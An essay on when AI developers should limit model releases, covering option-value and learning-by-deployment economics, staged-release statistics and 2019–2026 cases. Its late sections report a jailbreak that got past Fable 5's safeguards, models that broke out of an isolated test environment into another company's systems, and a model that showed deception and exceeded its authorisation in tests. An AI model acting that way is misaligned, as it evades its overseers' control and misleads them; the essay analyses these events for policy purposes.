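The older methods are still useful to an AI developer that has no reference level. The EPA declines to set a reference dose when too much data is missing, and the developer should likewise admit that it can't state a margin instead of calling one "appropriate" or "sufficient". That wouldn't always mean withholding the model. Under a rule like the one for exploratory fisheries, the developer would list the measurements it needs and give access to only about as many users as those measurements require. If the first exposure could do the full damage, as with TGN1412, it would need laboratory evidence before giving anyone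 access.

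## Deployment as a source of the missing evidence

A developer that keeps a model from outsiders can still test it in a laboratory, but can't observe how many outsiders would misuse it or how often real defences would stop them. If the harm is uncertain because these things are unknown, the limit blocks the evidence that could justify lifting it. A developer that puts the probability of the harmful case at 40% and learns nothing new will have the same estimate next year, and will withhold the model again for the same reason.

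How serious this problem is depends on where the evidence comes from. Society may learn by waiting, through laboratory study or the passage of time, or it may learn by deploying the model. If it learns by deployment, the amount it learns depends on how many people use the model. Economists who assume society learns by waiting mostly recommend a slow release, while those who assume it learns by deployment often recommend a faster one.

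### Option value

The economic case for delay goes back to two 1974 papers on protecting nature, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets*. If people leave a valley wild this year, they can still build on it next year, but once they build, they can't restore it. When they expect to learn more about what the valley is worth, leaving it alone has extra value because they can use what they learn. The OECD defines this extra value, called quasi-option value, as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only where there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

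Suppose, in the running example, that a release is permanent, the harmful case has a probability of 25%, and results in the second of two periods count for 0.9 as much as results in the first. Releasing the model now gives an expected gain of 2.5 in the first period and 2.25 in the second, or 4.75 in total. If the developer waits and one period of study reveals whether the model is harmful, it will release the model only if it is harmless, for an expected gain of 0.9 × 0.75 × 10 = 6.75. Waiting gives up the 2.5 from the first period, but the information raises the expected gain in the second by 4.5.

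If the study reveals nothing, waiting loses 2.5. Irreversibility alone is therefore no reason to delay. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that irreversibility favours restraint in more problems than economists had generally recognised, including all those where information is worth more to people who have more freedom to act on it. Restraint preserves that freedom, but it also reduces the amount of evidence when the evidence comes from deployment.

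### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies this reasoning to AI. In its model, each sector of the economy chooses when to replace an old technology with a new one that improves faster. The new technology may be capable of causing a disaster. If a disaster happens, some of the sectors using the new technology can't switch back, so they continue to suffer damage.

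Each year without a disaster makes people more confident that none will come. If the initial probability is μ₀ and a dangerous technology causes its disaster at an average rate of λ a year, the probability after t quiet years is

μ(t) = μ₀e^(−λt) ÷ (1 − μ₀ + μ₀e^(−λt))

In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, a new technology initially has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a dangerous one takes an average of 20 years to cause a disaster. The probability that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and 3% after 40. Sectors where a disaster would do little damage should adopt it first, and the others should follow as confidence in its safety grows. If the old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%, full adoption takes about 40 years.

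If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. Faster improvement justifies later adoption when the damage from a disaster would exceed what the technology produces. The damage grows with the technology's abilities, and most of the benefits lie further in the future, so a few years' delay loses a smaller share of them. In sectors with smaller damage, faster improvement justifies earlier adoption.

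These figures are a poor guide to how long to withhold a particular AI model. In the example, the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so delaying it early on sacrifices almost no benefit. By the paper's formula, even the least risky sectors wait about 18 years to adopt it in the slower case. A model that can already repair software has large benefits from the first day, and a limit on it may stop being useful within months, once attackers can get an equivalent.

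The most important assumption is that evidence arrives at the same rate however many sectors use the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman defend this by arguing that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. This is partly true for AI, because a developer can learn from its rivals. Once an open-weight model with similar capabilities is public, anyone can observe how criminals use it, and a company that has held back gets this evidence without adding to the harm. But not every developer can wait for another to go first, and by the time the evidence arrives, the limit may no longer prevent much harm.

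### Learning by deployment

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, treats deployment as a way to learn whether a technology is harmful. In the model, deploying a harmful technology in the first of two periods reveals the harm with a probability equal to the deployment level. Full release is therefore certain to reveal the harm, half release has an even chance of doing so, and withholding the technology reveals nothing. A harmless technology never produces a false alarm.

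In the running example, let μ be the initial probability of the harmful case, x the deployment level in the first period, and 0.9 the weight on the second. Suppose first that the developer can withdraw the model. If harm appears it withdraws the model, and if none appears it can release the model fully. The expected result is

V(x) = x(10 − 30μ) + 0.9[10(1 − μ) − 20μ(1 − x)]

The first term is the expected result of the first period. The bracket is the expected result of full release after a quiet first period, with a gain of 10 if the model is harmless and a loss of 20 if it is harmful but nobody noticed. If the bracket is negative, the developer withholds the model in the second period and the bracket counts as zero.

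Each additional user changes V by a constant amount, apart from one upward bend where the bracket stops counting as zero. The best choice is therefore always full release or none. Full release gives

10 − 30μ + 0.9 × 10(1 − μ) = 19 − 39μ

This is positive when μ is below 19/39, or about 0.49. The one-period expected-value rule favors release only when μ is below one in three, so the chance to learn makes release worthwhile for a fairly pessimistic developer. At μ = 0.4, full release loses an expected 2 in the first period and gains an expected 5.4 in the second. The January 2024 manuscript gives a cutoff that would be about 0.90 for these numbers, but that results from a sign error in the last step of its proof.

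Now suppose that the release is permanent. If harm appears, the developer can avoid expanding access but can't reduce it, so it goes on losing 20x. This subtracts another term:

V(x) = x(10 − 30μ) + 0.9[10(1 − μ) − 20μ(1 − x) − 20μx²]

Setting the slope to zero gives the best first-period level:

x = 1/2 + (10 − 30μ)/(36μ)

The manuscript's printed formula for this level also does not follow from its stated objective, and it would give a value above 1 at μ = 0.25. The table shows the levels that follow from that objective.

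| Probability of the harmful case | No learning | Learning, release can be withdrawn | Learning, release is permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 0.78 |
| 1/3 | any level | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.37 | 0 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0.45 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the last column, the best release level is 1 up to a probability of about 0.21, then falls gradually to about 0.41 just below a probability of 0.375. Above 0.375, the losses from a release of any size outweigh the value of the information it provides, so the best level drops to zero. The intermediate levels arise because a larger release is more likely to reveal harm but leaves fewer people who can still be protected from it. The value of the information is proportional to x(1 − x), which is largest at one half.

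Most real cases lie between the two columns. If there is an even chance that a release can't be withdrawn, the best level at μ = 0.4 is about 0.72, but the expected gain is less than 0.1. Even a developer that can withdraw its model can't undo the damage already done. This may matter little for fraud, but withdrawing the model after a pandemic has started would prevent hardly any of the harm.

Learning by deployment also reduces disagreement between experts about whether to release a model. Under the one-period rule, an expert who puts the probability of harm at 5% would release the model and one who puts it at 45% would not. If the release is reversible and the learning is reliable, both would release it, though an expert at 50% would still refuse.

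### What the case for faster release depends on

Gans assumes that full release is certain to reveal a harmful model. Investigators have struggled to tell how much any one model contributed to the cyberattacks of autumn 2026, so a harmful model could stay on the market for a long time without anyone being able to show that it had caused harm. If full release had only an even chance of revealing the harm, the cutoff for a reversible release would fall from 0.49 to about 0.40. If it revealed nothing, the cutoff would return to one third.

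Gathering evidence without deployment, which Gans calls "lab learning", may also be better than releasing the model. If the probability that the model is harmful is 40% (μ = 0.4), full release is worth 3.4. Waiting one period for a laboratory test is worth more if the test would catch a harmful model at least 72% of the time; otherwise, full release is better. When release is permanent, even a test that catches half of harmful models can be useful, because a clean result lowers the probability of harm from 40% to 25% and makes later release worthwhile.

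*Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of Gans's argument, concludes that unless people are very worried, a pause makes sense only if they can learn about the harms during it. This is a fair test for any limit. A developer that withholds a model for six months should be able to name the studies it will finish in that time and the results that would lead it to release the model.

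Gans doubts that laboratories can anticipate effects that arise only when many people change their behaviour. A school trial, for example, might show that students use AI to avoid work but miss the better ways of learning that develop over several years. This argument is more convincing for education and employment than for hacking, where tests on isolated networks could reveal a lot, though not how many people would attack.

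Under Gans's assumptions, small pilots can fail to provide enough evidence to change the decision on wider release. When the prior probability of harm is 40% (μ = 0.4), releasing the model to 10% of users has a 10% chance of revealing harm if there is any. If the pilot reveals none, the probability of harm falls only to 37.5%, which is still too high for wider release. The developer would withhold the model whatever the pilot showed, so it has taken a risk for information it can't use. At this prior, a pilot has to include more than 25% of users before finding no harm can change the decision.

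*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans 2024), a commentary, recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to identify harms while the damage can still be limited. That advice is reasonable if the first users reveal more about harms than later users do. The formal analysis rules out that possibility by assuming that learning is proportional to deployment.

### Test releases

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, allow the first users to teach more. In their analysis, a release to n people produces useful information with probability

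(n/κ)^α

where κ is the number of people needed to be certain of learning something, and α is below 1. With α = 1/2 and κ equal to the whole population, a test on 1% of people has a 10% chance of producing the information, and a test on 25% has a 50% chance.

Suppose that this information settles whether the model is harmful, which is more than Guerreiro and colleagues assume. In the running example at μ = 0.5, a test on a share x of users loses an expected 5x. With probability √x it settles the question, and half the time the model is harmless and the developer can then release it. The expected result is

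−5x + 0.9 × 5√x

The best test includes about 20% of users and has an expected gain of about 1. Under Gans's assumptions, the developer would have released nothing at this prior. If testing 10% of users were enough to be certain, the best test would include exactly 10%, and its expected gain would be 4. The case for a small release therefore depends on how quickly evidence accumulates with the first users, which nobody has measured for AI misuse.

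Developers tend to choose too large a release because they bear only part of the harm. If the developer in this example bore half the harm, its expected gain from full release would be 2.5, and it would skip the test. Guerreiro and colleagues show that making developers pay for the damage solves this problem only if developers and the regulator agree about the risks. An optimistic developer expects to pay little and releases too widely. A regulator could correct for optimism by charging in advance, but it can't observe what developers believe, and developers would have a reason to feign pessimism to lower the charge.

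The recommended policy is approval in two stages. A regulator either permits general release or first requires a test on a limited number of users. After a test, it uses the results to decide whether to allow wider release or order withdrawal. Unlike a tax, this policy doesn't require the regulator to know what the developer believes, but the regulator does need to know how much a test of a given size would reveal. Withdrawal also has to be possible, because the results are useful only if the regulator can act on them.

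Guerreiro and colleagues cite Project Glasswing as a real example of such a test, describing it as a restricted release designed to generate information about risks. But the partners' main job was to find and repair flaws. The economists' analysis also treats households as identical, so any group of them represents the rest, but Anthropic chose Glasswing's partners because they were unlike the people it was worried about.

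### Quotas when the developer knows more

A regulator may not know what, if anything, a developer is learning. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the policy with the best worst-case result across all the ways the developer might learn. They assume that development can't be reversed and that, given the same belief about the danger, the developer wants to go further than the regulator.

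A fixed fee combined with a hard quota provably achieves the best guarantee. Below the quota, the developer pays nothing extra for going further, so it has no financial reason to ignore bad news. If it becomes worried enough to stop, the more cautious regulator would also want it to stop. The developer must stop at the quota, no matter how good its private evidence seems.

The quota protects against what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, in which a developer becomes confident enough to continue although a regulator with the same evidence would not. Suppose a developer bears half of the harm in the running example. It breaks even when the probability of the harmful case is two in three, while society breaks even at one in three. Both initially put that probability at 70%, and a harmful model would have a 10% chance of causing a visible disaster each month. After two quiet months the probability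 falls to 65% and the developer wants to release the model, but society should wait for 15 quiet months in total.

In the worst case under policies without a quota, such as a tax that rises steadily with development, the developer at first learns nothing. Later, bad news could arrive at any time, and its absence keeps the developer just confident enough to continue. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society's losses can then be unlimited. They consider this pattern natural for technologies whose harms are rare and extreme, because nothing happens for a long time even if the danger is real.

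The absence of a disaster can also mislead people who bear all of the harm, if they overestimate how soon one would have occurred. If a harmful model has a 10% chance of causing a visible disaster each month, twelve months without one lower the probability that the model is harmful from 50% to 22%. If the monthly chance is only 2%, the probability falls only to 44%. In the running example, 22% supports full release, while 44%, without further learning, supports none. The developer can't tell from the record which monthly chance is right, because the record is the same in both cases.

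*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by waiting with learning by deployment. The regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in control, using only its own information, and caps the developer at that path. The cap can rise faster or slower as the regulator learns. In the permanent version of the running example, a regulator that learned as Gans assumes and started at 25% would allow deployment of 0.78 in the first period, then full release only if no harm had appeared.

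This speed limit provably has the best worst-case result across everything the developer might know and a wide range of what it might want. The developer must know at least as much as the regulator, and must either gain more than society from success or lose less from failure. If such a developer moves more slowly than the limit allows, it has reason to be cautious, and society has at least as much reason. When the number of possible levels is finite, the speed limit is also the only one of the policies with this guarantee that the regulator would never later want to replace.

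This second result is useful because a limit does little if everyone expects the regulator to abandon it under pressure. But the proof applies to a regulator that pursues society's interests, so it doesn't show that a limit would survive lobbying or a new government with different aims.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also allow the two sources of evidence to affect each other. Some side effects become visible only after enough time at a given scale, and later discoveries can change the meaning of earlier results. For example, an intruder may stay hidden in a network for months, so a pilot that looked harmless in May may look different by December. A regulator that raises the cap each month without allowing for such delays would be treating incomplete evidence as evidence of safety.

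The policies in the two papers still require a starting probability of harm. They protect against the worst way a developer might learn, but not against an error in the regulator's own estimate. If the regulator starts at 1% when 50% would have been justified, its cap will be far too high.

Koh and Sanguanmoo apply their reasoning to the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. With hindsight they think the call was premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and continued scaling had taught people a great deal. The first reason is weaker than the second because it treats the absence of disaster as evidence, which their earlier paper warns against. They wrote this in June 2026, before the autumn's rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks.

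### How much a quiet release can rule out

If each of n participants independently has a probability p of causing harm, the chance that none of them does is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate consistent with a quiet result, at the usual 95% level of confidence, is the one for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

| Participants without an incident | Highest rate not excluded | Harmful users among a million at that rate |
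|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 58,000 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 15,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The first two rows are roughly the size of Project Glasswing in April and in June. Fifty partners without an incident would rule out only rates above about 6%. If the true rate were 1%, there would still be a 61% chance of seeing no incident among them. To rule out a rate of one in a million, a developer would need three million users without an incident, and reaching that many users would more or less mean releasing the model.

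The length of observation matters as much as the number of partners. Observing 50 partners for two months provides a little over eight partner-years of evidence. If no incidents occur in that time, the result rules out only rates above about 0.36 incidents per partner per year. At that rate, the 50 partners would have about 18 incidents a year.

The table also assumes that participants are independent, but colleagues share security rules, training and managers. If 1,000 users come from 50 organisations with 20 users each, and the correlation between colleagues is 0.2, they provide about as much information as 208 independent users. The bound then rises from 0.3% to about 1.4%.

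These bounds assume that every incident is detected, but a developer may miss some. If monitoring catches half of all misuse, detecting no incidents among 3,000 users rules out only rates above 0.2%. A developer can estimate the share it catches by having its testers pose as customers and stage attacks without telling the monitoring team.

Whether an upper bound on the rate of misuse is low enough depends on the damage the misuse could do. A rate of 0.1% might be acceptable for misuse that costs a few hundred dollars each time and that the developer can stop, but it would be far too high for misuse that could start a pandemic. For the gravest harms, a release without incidents is weak evidence of safety, because incidents would be unlikely even if the danger were unacceptable.

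### Vetted users and everyone else

A larger group of vetted partners would narrow the bound only for people like them, not for the public.

Suppose that one in 1,000 members of the public would misuse a model and that vetting stops 99% of these people. A group of 50 vetted users then has a 99.95% chance of including no one who would misuse it. If one in ten members of the public would misuse the model, the chance is still about 95%. A pilot in which no one misuses the model therefore hardly helps to distinguish between these two cases, although misuse by the public would be a hundred times more common in the second.

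Vetted users can still show how many flaws the model finds in real software, how quickly maintainers repair them, whether the model causes accidents, whether it works on systems that testers haven't simplified, and whether access leaks to outsiders. Most of this evidence concerns the benefits, the model's skill and the state of the defences. It improves the estimates of s and b in the formula for expected harm, but not of m, the share of people who would attack.

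To learn about m, a developer has to admit people who resemble the next group of users. It could choose ordinary applicants at random from a waiting list, give them limited permissions and watch for misuse. If it admitted 3,000 such users and saw no incidents, it would have some grounds for admitting a larger group from the same list, but much weaker grounds for removing the identity checks, because that would change who applies.

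Random selection still tends to miss rare attackers. If there are ten capable criminal groups among ten million applicants, a random 1% sample has about a 90% chance of including none of them. Any that are selected may behave well while they know they are being watched, and wait for general release. Skilled testers therefore have to imitate these attackers, and intelligence agencies may have to estimate how many exist.

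Developers can gather some of the missing evidence by deploying a model with safeguards. If the model blocks dangerous requests, its developer can count how many people make them while giving those people little help. The count is imperfect, since many blocked requests come from students or legitimate researchers, and careful attackers may not ask at all. But a sudden increase in blocked requests, or a group of accounts working through the steps of an attack, would be evidence about intent that no laboratory trial could supply.

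### When a stage is worth its risk

For a developer that would otherwise withhold the model, a stage is worth its risk only if a quiet result could change the decision. Let r be the chance that the stage would reveal harm if the model is harmful. In the running example, a quiet result justifies wider release only if

r > (30μ − 10)/(20μ)

A staged release must have more than a 25% chance of revealing harm when μ is 0.4, more than 50% when μ is 0.5, and more than 79% when μ is 0.7. Expected losses during the stage raise these thresholds slightly. At μ = 0.4, a release to 5% of users therefore needs at least a 26% chance of revealing harm, far more than its share of users suggests.

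A staged release can plausibly supply the missing evidence when harmful events are frequent, appear quickly, leave records the developer can read, and are caused by the kind of people admitted at that stage. Fraud with a hosted model fits these conditions fairly well. A few thousand ordinary users might reveal common forms of abuse within weeks, and the developer could close the abusers' accounts before admitting more people. The developer should decide before the release what would count as a bad result and who has the authority to act on it, because a company already earning money from the release has a reason to explain incidents away.

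A staged release is less suited to measuring the harm from hacking skills, because the developer often can't see whether an attack succeeded. The developer could first test the model on isolated networks, then release it in stages to learn how many users attempt attacks, but it would also need investigations of real breaches.

For biological weapons, a staged release without safeguards would rarely be justified. Attempts are so rare that the release would probably pass without one whether or not the model was dangerous, and the first clear sign of harm could be a catastrophic attack. Larger laboratory trials and records of blocked requests can provide evidence at much lower risk.

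Only what a developer learns before publishing a model's weights can affect the decision to publish them. A hosted release can supply some of that evidence, but only about use with filters and monitoring in place. To estimate how people would use the downloaded model, the developer would also need tests of the model without those protections and evidence from comparable models that are already public.

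## Limits placed on AI models and what it took to lift them

AI developers have seldom waited for evidence about harm before lifting a limit. Since 2019 they have lifted limits mainly because safeguards had improved or similar models had become available. When each of the limits below ended, no one had estimated how much harm it was preventing.

### GPT-2 in 2019

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write convincing fake news, and withheld the full version. Anyone could judge the capability from samples of its writing, but nobody knew how many people would use it to deceive others or how much damage they would do. Some researchers considered the decision a wise precaution and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*.

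In May OpenAI began what it called a staged release, publishing larger and larger versions of the model. Its policy team reported on the effects after six months, and the full model came out in November. By then the feared harms had not appeared, which The Decoder attributes partly to the alternatives already available.

The staged release was a better test than withholding every version would have been, because people could misuse the smaller ones. It was still a weak test of the full model, which was limited because it was more fluent. Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, doubted the staged release had been particularly useful, because others could easily replicate the work, but thought it might set a precedent.

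Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, told the US Congress that the staged release was a prototype for responsible norms. Most of the industry instead chose to test a model, add safeguards and then release it. Clark later co-founded Anthropic, which has used both approaches.

### Claude Opus 4 in 2025

Anthropic's safety policy in May 2025 required the company to make a positive case that a new model was far enough below each capability threshold, or else apply stronger safeguards. One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

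Anthropic couldn't make that case for Claude Opus 4. The model clearly outperformed its predecessor on proxy tasks related to such weapons, and some outside testers told Anthropic that it behaved qualitatively differently from any model they had tested. Anthropic had not concluded that the model crossed the threshold, and its small planning trials could not show whether it did.

Anthropic released Opus 4 to everyone, with protections called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) that reduced the help an attacker could get from it. The main protection was a group of classifiers, separate AI systems that read requests and answers and block a narrow range of dangerous content, at first only about biological weapons. Vetted organisations could apply for exemptions. Anthropic also made the model's weights harder to steal, for instance by limiting how fast data could leave its systems.

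Anthropic had started preparing these safeguards after its previous model, which was well below the threshold. It wanted time to find and fix problems before the safeguards became necessary. Starting early made the precaution much less disruptive, because the company didn't have to delay Opus 4 while it built the safeguards.

Anthropic said it would keep evaluating Opus 4 and might return to its ordinary protections if the stronger ones proved unnecessary. Instead, the stronger protections became standard, and by June 2026 Anthropic was using ASL-3 classifiers on all its recent frontier models.

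In February 2026 Anthropic described a "zone of ambiguity" about its models' biological risks. The models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the results came in.

A limit that ends only when someone resolves such a doubt may therefore last indefinitely. This is tolerable for the ASL-3 classifiers because they block little legitimate work and add only moderate computing costs. The same condition would be much harder to defend for a limit that kept a whole model from the public.

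### From Mythos Preview to a public model

The evidence of capability was stronger for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. In one test on known flaws in the Firefox browser, it produced 181 working attacks, while Anthropic's previous best model had produced two in several hundred attempts. Neither Anthropic nor the British government's testers had estimated how much harm a general release would cause.

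Anthropic limited the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, allowed them to use it only for cybersecurity work, and offered them up to $100 million in usage credits. According to The Decoder, the company planned to introduce and refine new safeguards on a less dangerous model before making models of this class widely available. Because this condition concerned the safeguards, Anthropic could meet it without learning how many people would carry out attacks or how much damage they would do.

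The company first widened the programme, adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries. On 9 June, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, it released a new model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, which had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, and Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted Glasswing partners.

The model underlying Fable 5 was slightly better at hacking than the one Anthropic had withheld in April. But when Fable 5's classifiers detected a request about hacking, they passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that this made Fable 5 about as good as Opus 4.8 at such tasks. In the earlier formula, Anthropic had greatly increased N (the number of people with access) while trying to keep s (the chance that an attempt produces a working attack) close to its value for models already on sale.

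This was a reasonable way to end the limit, because as long as the safeguards held, Anthropic didn't need to know how much harm the model would cause without them. It still had to know how often the safeguards would fail and what users could do when that happened.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In the month before the launch, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on those safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards. No one found a universal jailbreak, a method of prompting that gets past the safeguards for a wide range of dangerous tasks. Anthropic also kept customers' data for 30 days so it could investigate bypasses.

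Anthropic also built a safety margin into the classifiers. It set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that an attacker who got slightly past the boundary would still be some distance from anything dangerous. Many users complained that the safeguards were too broad.

On Friday 12 June, three days after the release, the US government issued an export-control directive requiring Anthropic to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone and left its other models available.

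The government's directive in effect restricted access for only some people, but the developer couldn't tell them apart from other users, so it suspended access for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls and advises developers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #75*, the administration had never before ordered an AI company to restrict access to a model.

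#### What each side said about the bypass

The directive followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way to get past some of Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic considered this a minor finding. After reviewing the report with the government and Amazon, it tested other models on the same material. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) states that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the single demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave access to routine defensive work but to none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

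Anthropic also objected to how the government had acted. The letter contained no details of the security concern, and by 12 June the company had received only verbal evidence of the bypass. Anthropic argued that if every company had to recall a model over one narrow bypass, new releases would essentially stop, because no developer can make a model that nobody can bypass.

The government's public explanation was much less detailed. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the administration cited national security and feared that hostile actors could get past the model's guardrails. The Center for AI Safety made a fuller case for intervention, arguing that Anthropic itself had judged the model too dangerous to release without safeguards, so Fable 5 might pose the same danger if people could easily get past them.

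Anthropic tested how much this bypass added to tools people already had. If the results are right, the reported outputs added almost no risk, although the company had an obvious interest in that result. The argument for intervention is about what the next bypass might let people do. A bypass reported within days of release is some evidence that there are others. Anthropic had itself written that someone would probably find a universal jailbreak eventually, and nobody had measured how much harm that would cause.

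Even so, the directive was too broad for the danger. Most people used Fable 5 for work unrelated to hacking. The directive also covered Mythos 5, which trusted defenders were using with fewer safeguards anyway, so a way around Fable 5's safeguards was little evidence of danger in letting those defenders keep Mythos 5. The government may have had intelligence that it couldn't publish, but nothing it made public explains why the limit had to be so broad.

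#### What changed before the controls ended

On 26 June the government approved access to Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations, which Bove puts at over 100 companies and federal agencies. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The main technical change was a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. At exactly 99%, a person who made 100 independent attempts would have a 63% chance of getting at least one answer. Anthropic says the few answers that get through aren't detailed enough to help an attacker, and repeated attempts would give its monitoring more chances to detect them. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Researchers at the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic,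 found both extraordinarily strong.

Anthropic also made several promises to the government. It will provide early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, together with their safeguards, and tell officials about significant bypasses. It will also supply staff and computing power for government testing. With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, it began drafting a common way to score how serious a bypass is. The proposed score has four parts:

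- how far the bypass takes a user beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

Such a score would have been useful in June. If Anthropic's tests were right, the Amazon finding would have scored very low on the first part, and an outside tester could have checked this within days. But the score measures only how much a bypass helps, which is one part of the harm response.

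It is hard to tell which of these changes persuaded the government. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests, which could mean much more than a classifier. In a separate dispute, the Defense Department had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to allow some military and surveillance uses of its models. Bove also notes that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had reasons to avoid a long conflict.

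The government did not publish a test that Fable 5 had failed in June and passed by July. Other developers could learn from the case that cooperation helps, but not how strong their safeguards have to be.

### Limits at OpenAI

OpenAI has also restricted access in a dangerous field of knowledge by limiting who can use GPT-Rosalind, its model for life-science research. Restricting a specialist model hurts the public less than restricting a general one, because most people have no use for it. Those who lose out are mainly researchers who don't qualify for access.

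OpenAI relied mostly on safeguards to manage the risk of hacking. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September, was its first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in its own policy. With the right tools, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released it with much stronger protections against harmful use. By then both companies were responding to a model's hacking ability by adding safeguards and releasing it, though each kept the fullest access for selected users.

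Later that month OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, for a different reason. It had planned to release the model in October. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation and telling users what it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour in internal tests than the earlier model, and sometimes tried to use outside tools even when this could be unsafe.

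OpenAI had seen such behaviour over the summer, when two models it was testing broke out of an isolated environment and into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. It then paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation and monitoring.

OpenAI had measured the behaviour it was worried about in GPT-6.1 Astra, so its decision on that model was not a precautionary limit in the same sense as the others. Without recruiting volunteers or estimating how many criminals there are, testers can give a model thousands of tasks and count how often it exceeds its instructions. If an older model does so in 1% of runs and a new one in 2%, about 2,300 runs of each would give testers an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

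The condition for lifting the limit is also clearer, because the developer can retrain the model and repeat the tests. OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. Some judgement is still needed because, as Jain described, a model that never oversteps may also give up too easily. GPT-6.1 Astra gave up less easily than earlier models. How often a model oversteps is also only part of the harm response, since one serious breach can matter more than a thousand trivial ones. A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested.

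### Anthropic's November pause

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company would stop releasing new frontier models to the public until its filters against misuse improved. It also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei said no incident had prompted this.

The pause extends the approach used for Mythos Preview to models in general. Lifting it again depends on safeguards. Anthropic can test those but mostly can't test harm, so the pause has a more plausible end than a promise to wait until somebody has measured the harm. However, Anthropic will judge whether its own filters are good enough, and it loses revenue every month it goes without a new model. A published target, such as how much effort outside experts must spend to find a serious bypass, would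 make it harder for the company to lower the standard later.

### Standards of proof

A standard of proof determines what happens when the evidence is inconclusive. The right standard depends on the cost of each mistake. If a decision-maker cares about expected results, it should limit a model when the probability of the harmful case exceeds

cost of a mistaken limit ÷ (cost of a mistaken limit + cost of a mistaken release)

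In the running example this is 10/30, or one in three, which is the break-even probability. If a mistaken release would cause a net loss of 200, the standard falls to 10/210, or about 5%. American courts decide most civil cases on whether a claim is more likely than not, which is the right standard only when the two possible mistakes do equal harm.

When the harm from a capability has not been measured, the side that has to meet the standard usually loses. If credible estimates of the probability run from 1% to 50%, for example, neither a developer nor a government can show whether it is above or below one in three.

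| Arrangement | Who has to show what | Who bears the cost of ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy before February 2026 | The company shows that a model is well below a threshold, or adds safeguards | The company and its users |
| Anthropic's policy since then | The company explains why the benefits justify the overall risk | Whoever loses if the company misjudges, often the public |
| The June 2026 directive | The government decides, without publishing its evidence | The company and its users |
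| Amodei's proposal for a regulator | Outside testers assess the model and the government decides | The company or the public, depending on the wording |
| Anthropic's leaked bill | The government shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | The public |

#### Anthropic's scaling policy

The first version of Anthropic's scaling policy, from 2023, included fixed margins, such as a sixfold buffer in its testing rules. The company dropped that buffer in 2024 because it thought the science of testing was too immature to determine how large a buffer should be. But it still had to show that a model was far enough from a threshold, so doubt about that distance led to more safeguards. GovAI notes that the company had also committed to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

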